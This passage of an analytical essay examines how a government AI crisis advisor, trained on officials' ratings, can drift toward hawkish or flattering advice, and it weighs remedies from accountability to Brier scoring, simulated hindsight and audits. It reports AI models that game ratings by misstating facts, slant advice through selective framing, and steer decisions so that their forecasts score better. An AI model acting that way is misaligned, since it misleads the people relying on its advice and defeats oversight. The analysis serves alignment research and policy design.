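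The reason has to be credible. In a further test, a credible source raised people's stated willingness to post by 11 points. A less credible source raised it by 5 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that credibility caused the difference, but the theory predicts such a difference. An assessment from a body that ministers already consider soft would give an official little protection.

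The experiment with conservatives shows that a respectable reason can protect any unpopular opinion. In a ministry where hawkish views were stigmatized, the same assessment could make Memo A easier to choose. The advisor also shouldn't supply the reason. If officials rewarded memos that gave them a way to justify an unpopular choice, training would favour reasons that sounded respectable, whether or not they were valid.

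### Changing what the rater sees

An agency can also keep its raters and change what it shows them. Officials could, for example, rate the reasoning before they see the recommendation. They would first read each memo's account of what the rival wants and what each response would probably lead to. They would score both accounts and could not change those scores after seeing the recommendations. An official's wish to be seen choosing the second warship could then have little effect on the scores, unless the official could guess which account led to it.

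The official could often guess which memo an analysis supports. One that stresses how the rival exploited past restraint plainly supports Memo A. If only the reasoning is scored, an advisor could also earn a high reward for a balanced analysis and then attach a hawkish recommendation to it. Language models in crisis simulations have already used the language of cooperation and stability to justify severe actions. Someone would therefore have to check whether each recommendation follows from its analysis. Outside raters could do this, since it requires less knowledge of naval affairs than the official needs.

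The agency could also collect the separate strategic and political scores described earlier and train the reward model only on the strategic ones. This changes the step from the rating to the learned reward. If even half of the original 0.7 carried over into the strategic scores, the result would be the same 35% as above, so the agency should run the test with a confidential opinion poll before training begins.

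A third change is to have an editor or a second language model rewrite the two memos to the same length and firmness before anyone rates them. There is fairly good evidence from crowdworkers that raters reward a tough tone, and this change is meant to prevent that.

Equalising the tone can remove information, though. If the outcome of talks is harder to predict than that of a patrol, an equally confident Memo B is misleading. It would be better to move the uncertainty from the prose into a table that gives a probability for each likely result of each response. Officials could then compare the two memos' uncertainty without interpreting "might" and "on balance".

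A reward model trained only on evenly worded memos learns nothing about how officials react to tone, so its scores for an unusually forceful memo could be almost arbitrary. During training, the advisor might learn a style that happened to score well. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the advisor's drafts through the same rewriting before scoring them, and check that the rewriting never changed a recommendation.

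### Making raters explain how they judged

Confidentiality may make officials careless, and one remedy is to require them to explain their ratings. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when having to answer for a judgment reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. An important distinction in this research is between accountability for outcomes, where an official has to answer for what the rival's navy did next, and accountability for process, where the official has to explain how they compared the memos.

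Process accountability seems better suited to this problem than outcome accountability. The result of a single incident depends heavily on luck, and an official who expects blame if a patrol ship is rammed may choose whichever memo would look better at an inquiry. An official who has to explain the comparison has a reason to read both memos and consider their likely consequences. This requirement directly affects how the official rates the memos, and it might improve their judgment of the merits as well as reduce the weight they give to looking strong.

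In three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks. The advantage did not extend to complex tasks, in which the clues have to be interpreted together. The frigate case is closer to the complex kind, because a second warship may deter the rival if the government also offers talks but provoke it if the government refuses them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews the benefits of process accountability and points out blind spots in the research behind them.

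The effect of asking officials to explain their ratings depends largely on who hears the explanation. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising professionals discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An official who had to justify a rating to a hawkish minister would probably do the same, and having to explain it in writing would increase the pressure.

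In Prendergast's model of yes-men, workers report honestly if they can't guess the manager's opinion. This suggests that the official should explain the rating to a reviewer outside the chain of command whose opinion on the dispute the official doesn't know. The ratings could stay confidential if the reviewer saw the explanation next to a code number instead of a name.

Collecting explanations on a large scale is possible, since Community Alignment's raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. But officials might make the same choice as before and then write a paragraph to justify it. An agency could test for this by having some officials write their explanation before choosing and others afterwards. If the order made no difference to the ratings, the explanations would probably add little besides paperwork.

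### Training the people who use the advisor

The proposals written most directly for armed forces concern sycophancy. Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that an AI system that agrees with its military users can reinforce their biases in the short term and make the whole organisation trust it too much in the long term. The Asser Institute's announcement of the article (2025) gives the example of a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there.

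The two main remedies Kwik considers are changing the model and training its users. Changing the model could include penalising wrong answers that agree with the user. Kwik regards user training as an important complement, because design alone can never fully prevent sycophancy. Officers would learn that the problem exists and how to avoid wording that triggers it. In the frigate case, the official would ask for the options without remarking that the last two responses were far too soft.

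Hiding the asker's opinion from the advisor affects the advisor's answers first, since a model can't match its answer to an opinion it hasn't been given. If officials also rate the answers, this leaves a general hawkish tilt in place, as does separating the asker from the rater.

Awareness alone may also help less than hoped. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels of increasing severity with no label, in an experiment with 2,610 people who sought advice about personal conflicts. The warnings changed how people saw the sycophantic AI and reduced their dependence on it, but didn't make them less susceptible to its influence. A label is much weaker than a training course, so this is only moderate evidence against Kwik's proposal.

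In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason why informed users can still go wrong. They simulated a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and a chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. With a fixed probability, the chatbot picks whatever best supports the user's opinion. Otherwise, it picks at random and reports truthfully. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

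Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and kept estimating how sycophantic it was, made this mistake much less often than users who trusted it. But when 10% to 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they still made it more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk declined because the sycophancy became easy to spot. A chatbot that could only choose among true facts misled informed users more than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

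An advisor that slants its advice only occasionally, and cites only real incidents, may therefore be the hardest for a trained officer to catch. The simulation is of long conversations about a single claim, so it is a loose guide to how someone reads two memos. It also concerns what users come to believe. Neither study measured whether warned users rate sycophantic answers lower, which is the effect that would matter for training.

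Teaching officers to recognise sycophancy could make a general hawkish tilt harder to see. A conciliatory official who has learned to distrust agreement may be reassured when the advisor recommends a second warship, because it has not told them what they wanted to hear. Kwik also proposes that armed forces develop tools and procedures to deal with sycophancy that persists despite training and technical fixes. One procedure would be to ask the advisor the same question twice, once with a conciliatory opinion attached and once with a hawkish one. If both memos recommended the second warship, the official could rule out flattery, but still couldn't tell whether the advice came from the facts of the dispute or from the preferences of earlier raters.

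## Scoring outcomes and correcting the reward

Every design so far trains the advisor on people's opinions of its memos. Outcome scoring instead rewards advice based on what later happened, so an official's wish to look strong doesn't directly affect the reward. However, it is hard to find enough outcomes to score.

### Scoring forecasts with the Brier rule

The developer would require each memo to attach probabilities to consequences that someone can observe. Memo A might put the chance of escalation at 0.2, with "escalation" defined in advance as the rival's navy ramming, boarding or firing on a government ship within 30 days. The Brier rule gives this forecast a cost of

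(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if escalation occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rival rams a ship in the second week. A forecast of 0.2 then costs 0.64, while a forecast of 0.7 costs only 0.09. If the month had passed quietly, the same forecasts would have cost 0.04 and 0.49.

A poor forecast can score well on a single incident by luck, but honest forecasts receive the lowest penalty on average. If the true chance of escalation is *q*, the average penalty for forecasting *p* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The table assumes a true chance of 30%.

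| Forecast | Cost if escalation occurs | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". *Forecasting* (2020) traces such scoring to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. If an advisor had learned to understate the danger of a second warship because officials liked memos that did so, this rule would push its forecasts back up. It would equally correct an advisor that exaggerated the danger.

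The rule trains only the forecasts, though, so an advisor could report honest probabilities and still recommend the second warship if officials' approval had trained the recommendation. Avoiding escalation is also not a government's only aim. A government that always gave way might never have a ship rammed and still lose the use of the waters. The memos would therefore need to forecast several consequences, including whether the patrols could continue, and the minister would have to decide how much each one matters.

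### Training models on real events

Several groups have trained language models on outcomes. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. On several dates before each event, the model searched the news available by then and gave a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward was the negative Brier score plus a small term for correct formatting.

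On 230 later events, the best version reduced the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. (Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, which is why these figures are higher than those for the frigate.)

Asking for forecasts at several dates turned the 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks and worked better than using one date per event. A model could likewise forecast the outcome of a naval dispute on the first, third and tenth days. But all three forecasts would share one outcome, so they would provide less information than forecasts of three separate disputes.

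Ye and colleagues also found that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training algorithm alters the scores. Their algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and its standard version divides the rewards by how much those rewards vary. They prove that this division can train the model toward the wrong probabilities. In their tests, it worsened the Brier scores but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

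Waiting for events makes training slow. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated about 52,000 questions from already published news articles about events the model was unlikely to know about. Their small model matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025. They rewarded both accuracy and Brier scores, because accuracy alone made the probabilities less reliable and Brier scores alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

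*FutureWorld* (2026) used live events instead, and forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes may drift towards predictions near 0% or 100%. In a crisis memo, a prediction of a "1% chance of escalation" would have the same effect as a tough tone.

These studies support using outcomes to improve forecasts of public events. They did not train models to recommend a course of action.

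### Few crises, and no result for the option not taken

A forecast of 70% can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that about 30% of such events should not happen, so a developer needs a large set of forecasts to check whether the probabilities are right. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of escalation at 20% whenever it is really 30%. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 660 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the error from Brier scores.

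No navy has had that many comparable incidents. Famous past crises are a poor substitute, because a language model's training data usually includes accounts of how they ended. Chandak and colleagues found that even hints about the answers in their training questions made the model worse at forecasting.

The delay can also be much longer than 30 days. A second warship might keep the peace for a month and start an arms race that takes ten years to become visible. A developer who scored only the first month would reward advice that postponed trouble.

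The remaining problem is that the government can adopt only one memo, and more data wouldn't solve that. If it sends the warship and the rival rams it, nobody learns what talks would have achieved. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an everyday example: sending a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which one was.

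Scoring only the chosen option can even reward false advice, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains for decisions in general. Suppose the advisor estimates a 90% chance of escalation if the government sends a second warship and a 30% chance if it opens talks. The government always takes the option with the lower forecast chance of escalation. If the advisor reports both estimates honestly, the government opens talks, and the advisor's average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

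If the advisor instead reports 95% for talks, the government sends the warship. The advisor's honest 90% forecast for the warship then receives an average penalty of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and nobody tests the false forecast about talks. The advisor earns a better score by steering the government into a nearly certain escalation, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists several remedies from research on paid advice, including choosing options partly at random and making advisers compete for scores. A government can't choose at random whether to send a warship. Training only on events that the advisor's forecasts couldn't have influenced would remove the incentive to steer. But it would leave a bias in the record, because governments may have sent warships mainly when they expected the rival to back down, which would make sending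 them look safer than it is.

Someone also has to decide what happened. If two hulls scrape in heavy seas, the official who liked Memo A may call it an accident and the rival's opponents may call it ramming. Della Penna's central rule is that advice may influence the decision but must not influence the label used to score it. Honest advice is sure to remain the best strategy if

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

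Here γ is how much better honest advice scores than dishonest advice under an independent evaluator, and *D* is what the adviser could gain from the decision itself. *L* is how strongly the payment depends on the evaluator's label, and ε is how far the adviser's own report can shift that label.

In training, a leftover reward for officials' approval would act much like *D*. Multiplying the outcome reward by ten would multiply γ and *L* by ten but leave *D* the same, so a larger outcome reward can outweigh the reward for approval. It can't compensate for an evaluator whom the memo has persuaded, because γ and 2*L*ε grow by the same factor. Whoever records the outcome should therefore use a definition written beforehand and not see the memos.

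### Rating advice after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* to simulate the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them. They argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating their own predictions of how it will turn out, and that an AI system can earn a higher rating by making those predictions too optimistic. In their method, a language model simulates what the user does next and what follows, and the rater judges the advice after seeing the simulation.

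They tested it on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. They scored the result −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

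A language model played the customers and raters during training. Trained on immediate ratings, one chatbot reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average result fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41, but the average result rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two finished chatbots.

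| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell from first impressions which advisor was better, and an official reading two confident memos may be in the same position. But the participants tested the chatbots and didn't train them, so the study doesn't show how human raters would use simulated consequences. The shopping task also has correct answers, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for longer chains of cause and effect.

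Real hindsight can change people's ratings too. In the field study *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings of a model's answers after acting on them, especially those for accuracy and relevance. An official could rate the frigate memos again a month later, but by then would also know how the newspapers had treated the minister. A developer who simulates the consequences can limit them to the rival's behaviour and leave out the reaction at home.

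### When the simulator is hawkish

Liang and colleagues argue that simulator errors do limited harm because the chatbot can't influence them. Their results support this for shopping. When they replaced the simulator with a much smaller model, the average result was 0.12, still far better than −0.71. A weak simulator makes more mistakes about televisions, but those mistakes needn't favour one kind of recommendation.

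A simulator of international crises could make mistakes that favor hawkish advice. If its rivals usually retreat when they see a second warship, raters will see Memo A succeed again and again. The advisor would benefit without manipulating anything. Suppose simulated hindsight completely removed the officials' wish to look strong, leaving only their judgment of the merits (−0.3) and the simulator's error. The table shows what the running example's advisor, which started at 30% hawkish memos, would recommend at β = 5.

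| Simulator's error | Reward gap | Hawkish memos |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 9% |
| Favours Memo A by 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| Favours Memo A by 0.7 | 0.4 | 76% |
| Favours Memo B by 0.3 | −0.6 | 2% |

An error of 0.7 would recreate the original distortion, which would then be harder to challenge because the officials could cite the simulated results as their reason.

A simulator that predicts a lot of escalation can favour either talks or hawkish advice, depending on what triggers the escalation. If simulated rivals attack only after seeing a warship, the simulator favours talks, but if they attack whatever the government does, talks look naive and sending the warship looks prudent. Elbaum and Panter recount that all the models in the original wargame study escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), by contrast, models facing geopolitical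 scenarios chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 valid decisions. Given such different results, a developer can't assume that a simulator is biased in a particular direction.

Some models may barely respond to events. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models whether deaths in a conflict would rise by more than 30% over the next month. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from heavily covered countries, including Israel and Iran, so it missed all five real escalations.

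Neither model had data on recent violence in that test, but giving them three months of event counts mostly made their forecasts worse. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence and ignored the country's name did better overall than both models. If a simulator behaved like these models, an incident near Myanmar might end in escalation after either memo. Raters would learn nothing from the simulated consequences and would probably rely on their initial preferences.

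A developer could look for such problems by simulating recent incidents that aren't in the model's training data, using the response the government actually chose. The developer could also change simulators. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) trains models to set economic policy in simulated economies and treats transfer from one simulator to another as a test of what they have learned. If an advisor became hawkish under only one of three crisis simulators, the developer would have good reason to suspect that simulator. Agreement between the three would be less reassuring if they all came from models trained on the same books on strategy.

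### Subtracting the bias from the reward

A developer could also keep the officials' ratings and correct the reward model afterwards. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Adapted to hawkish advice, it subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every hawkish memo:

λ = (1/β) · ln(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if this is negative.

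Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) among hawkish memos and *m*₀ is the average among restrained ones. In the running example, hawkish memos have a reward of 0.4 and restrained memos a reward of 0, so *m*₁ is e^(0.4β) and *m*₀ is 1. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.4β, and dividing by β gives λ = 0.4 at any optimisation pressure. Subtracting λ from the reward for hawkish memos gives both kinds a reward of 0, so the hawkish share stays at the base policy's 30%.

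The right target is 9% rather than the base policy's share, because the advisor would have recommended pressure in 9% of its memos if the officials had judged only the merits. To reach 9%, the developer would have to subtract 0.7, the full weight the officials put on looking strong, making the reward gap −0.3. To estimate that weight, the developer would have to vary the political pressure on raters, as in the earlier test with the minister. By a standard calculation, estimating it to within 0.1 would take about 6,300 independent ratings of mixed pairs.

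Shapira and colleagues apply their correction only where the user believes something false, so agreeing with the user is always a mistake in those cases. But hawkish advice is sometimes right. The next table compares the original crisis, in which restraint is slightly better, with a crisis in which pressure is better by 0.4. In both, officials give looking strong a weight of 0.7.

| Correction | Hawkish memos when restraint is better | Hawkish memos when pressure is better |
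|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 99% |
| Hold each crisis at the base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Subtract 0.4 everywhere | 30% | 93% |
| Subtract 0.7 everywhere | 9% | 76% |
| Subtract 1.0 everywhere | 2% | 41% |

Subtracting 0.7 gives the merits-based result in both crises, but subtracting 1.0 makes the advisor recommend restraint most of the time even when the officials' honest judgment favours pressure. Holding each crisis at the base rate is no safer, because it discards what the officials know about how the two crises differ.

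The base-rate rule can also set no penalty when one is needed. In the earlier case where officials put a weight of only 0.2 on looking strong, training already lowers the hawkish share, so the formula gives a penalty of zero. The share would stay at 21% instead of falling to 9%.

All of this assumes that a computer can recognise a hawkish memo. Suppose the detector misses one in five hawkish memos and the developer subtracts 0.7 from the reward of the rest. At β = 5, the missed memos keep their weight of 7.39, while the weight of the detected ones falls to 0.22. The advisor would then recommend pressure in 42% of its memos, compared with 9% under a perfect detector, and the detector would miss about nine in ten of those hawkish memos. If the detector missed only one in twenty, the share would still be 20%.

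The detector would probably miss memos that describe a blockade as "a framework for stability". Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a model can convey agreement through selective framing, and they expect that a model trained against an imperfect detector will learn to exploit its errors. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection, but they have not tested their own correction in training. A developer who used such a correction for hawkish advice would need people to reread samples of the advisor's memos throughout training, particularly those the detector had passed as restrained.

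### Written principles and automated judges

A developer could stop using officials' ratings instead of measuring their bias and subtracting it. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model gives the feedback by applying written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of supervision, since explicit rules needn't inherit human raters' biases.

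For the frigate memos, a principle might read, "Prefer the memo that describes the likely consequences of each response more accurately." No official then has to choose between memos, so fear of a minister or a committee can't influence the choice. The principles are also short enough for a parliament to read and dispute, unlike 10,000 individual choices by officials.

The wording of the judge's instructions can reintroduce the pressure toward hawkish advice. A ministry might ask for advice that "protects the country's credibility" or "avoids signalling weakness", and a judge that applied either phrase faithfully would favour Memo A. "Always prefer the less forceful option" would bias the judge the other way. If one phrase raised the hawkish memo's chance of winning a mixed pair from 43% to 50%, the reward gap would rise from −0.3 to zero, and the advisor would recommend pressure in 30% of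 its memos instead of 9%.

The experiments with judges told to value social harmony suggest that even harmless-looking wording needs testing. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites research in which slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning substantially altered judges' verdicts, and reordering the options reversed their preferences. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to a judge's instructions can pass benchmark checks and still shift its preferences, and that models trained on its verdicts learn the shift.

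A developer should therefore test every revision of the principles on the same set of mixed pairs about crises, showing each pair in both orders, and count how often the hawkish memo wins. A general benchmark of helpfulness would contain too few such pairs to reveal a change.

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem that Liang and colleagues identified either. The raters in their training runs were language models playing customers, and the chatbot still learned to mislead them when they rated it immediately. Those raters weren't applying principles, but any judge that sees only a memo can mistake a persuasive forecast for an accurate one.

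### Matched-scenario audits before release

Whichever reward is used in training, an agency can test the finished advisor before officials start using it. In a matched-scenario audit, the advisor answers several versions of the same crisis that differ in one detail. The audit could follow CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which swaps the countries in its scenarios. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of simulated military decisions, recommends further tests that vary the regional framing and replace anonymous countries with named ones.

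An audit of the frigate case could make these changes.

| Detail that changes | Result that needs explaining |
|---|---|
| The official's stated view (harder line, calm, or none) | The recommendation follows the official |
| The countries' names | One country gets more hawkish advice on the same facts |
| The language of the prompt, or losses described as missed gains | The recommendation changes although the choice is the same |
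| The facts that bear on the merits | The recommendation stays the same |

Advice that changes with the country named can be sound, because a model may know that one navy has a record of backing down and another of opening fire. Running the scenario with invented countries and stating those records in the text would show whether the names still matter when the facts are the same. The wording may also be worth varying. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found that models usually took more risks when the same geopolitical choice involved losses, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* suggests that prompts in different languages may draw on different assumptions in a model's training text.

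The table's last row matters most for detecting a general hawkish tilt. An advisor that recommended pressure to everybody 76% of the time would pass every test that swaps names or opinions, because the swaps would not change that rate. To detect the tilt, the auditors would have to change the merits of the case. In one version the rival has already apologised and withdrawn, and in another it is preparing to board a patrol ship. An advisor has a problem if it recommends a second warship in both versions, or if it has been overcorrected and recommends talks in both. For cases between these extremes, the auditors would still need the earlier comparison of three copies of one model.

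Large differences take few memos to detect. About 15 independent memos for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76% and 30%, but the same chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 30% would require about 1,400 for each. The agency should decide before the audit which differences would block a release, so that users' approval can't outweigh a warning as it did with GPT-4o.

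### Choosing the advisor that sounds toughest

Suppose a developer has done all this well, and its advisor recommends pressure in 9% of memos about incidents like the frigate's. Two competitors' advisors recommend it in 20% and 35% of such memos. The agency asks all three the same question in a demonstration, and the officials prefer the one that sounds toughest. If tone reflects the recommendations, they will buy the advisor that recommends pressure in 35% of memos. Their preference will then have shaped the advice the government receives, even though it never entered any developer's training data.

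Shapira and colleagues' result on best-of-*N* selection also applies here, with suppliers in place of draft memos. If 30% of advisors lean hawkish and these always sound tougher than the rest, an agency that picks the toughest-sounding of three random advisors will choose a hawkish one 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. With ten, it is 97%. More competition would therefore strengthen the selection for hawkish advisors.

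The effect can grow with each round of contracts. Losing suppliers can see which product won and make their own advisors firmer without collecting ratings from officials. They might add a sentence to the standing instructions, reword a principle or reduce the penalty on hawkish memos from 0.7 to 0.4. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* argues that a state's choice of model is a geopolitical decision because it shapes the advice the state receives.

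An agency could instead choose an advisor by its forecasting scores and audit results, and hide the suppliers' names during demonstrations. But officials would still decide how much weight to give those results relative to their own impression of the memos, and whether to renew the contract after a year of using the advisor. If they favor advisors that sound tough, suppliers will again be under pressure to make their advisors hawkish, even though training no longer rewards it.
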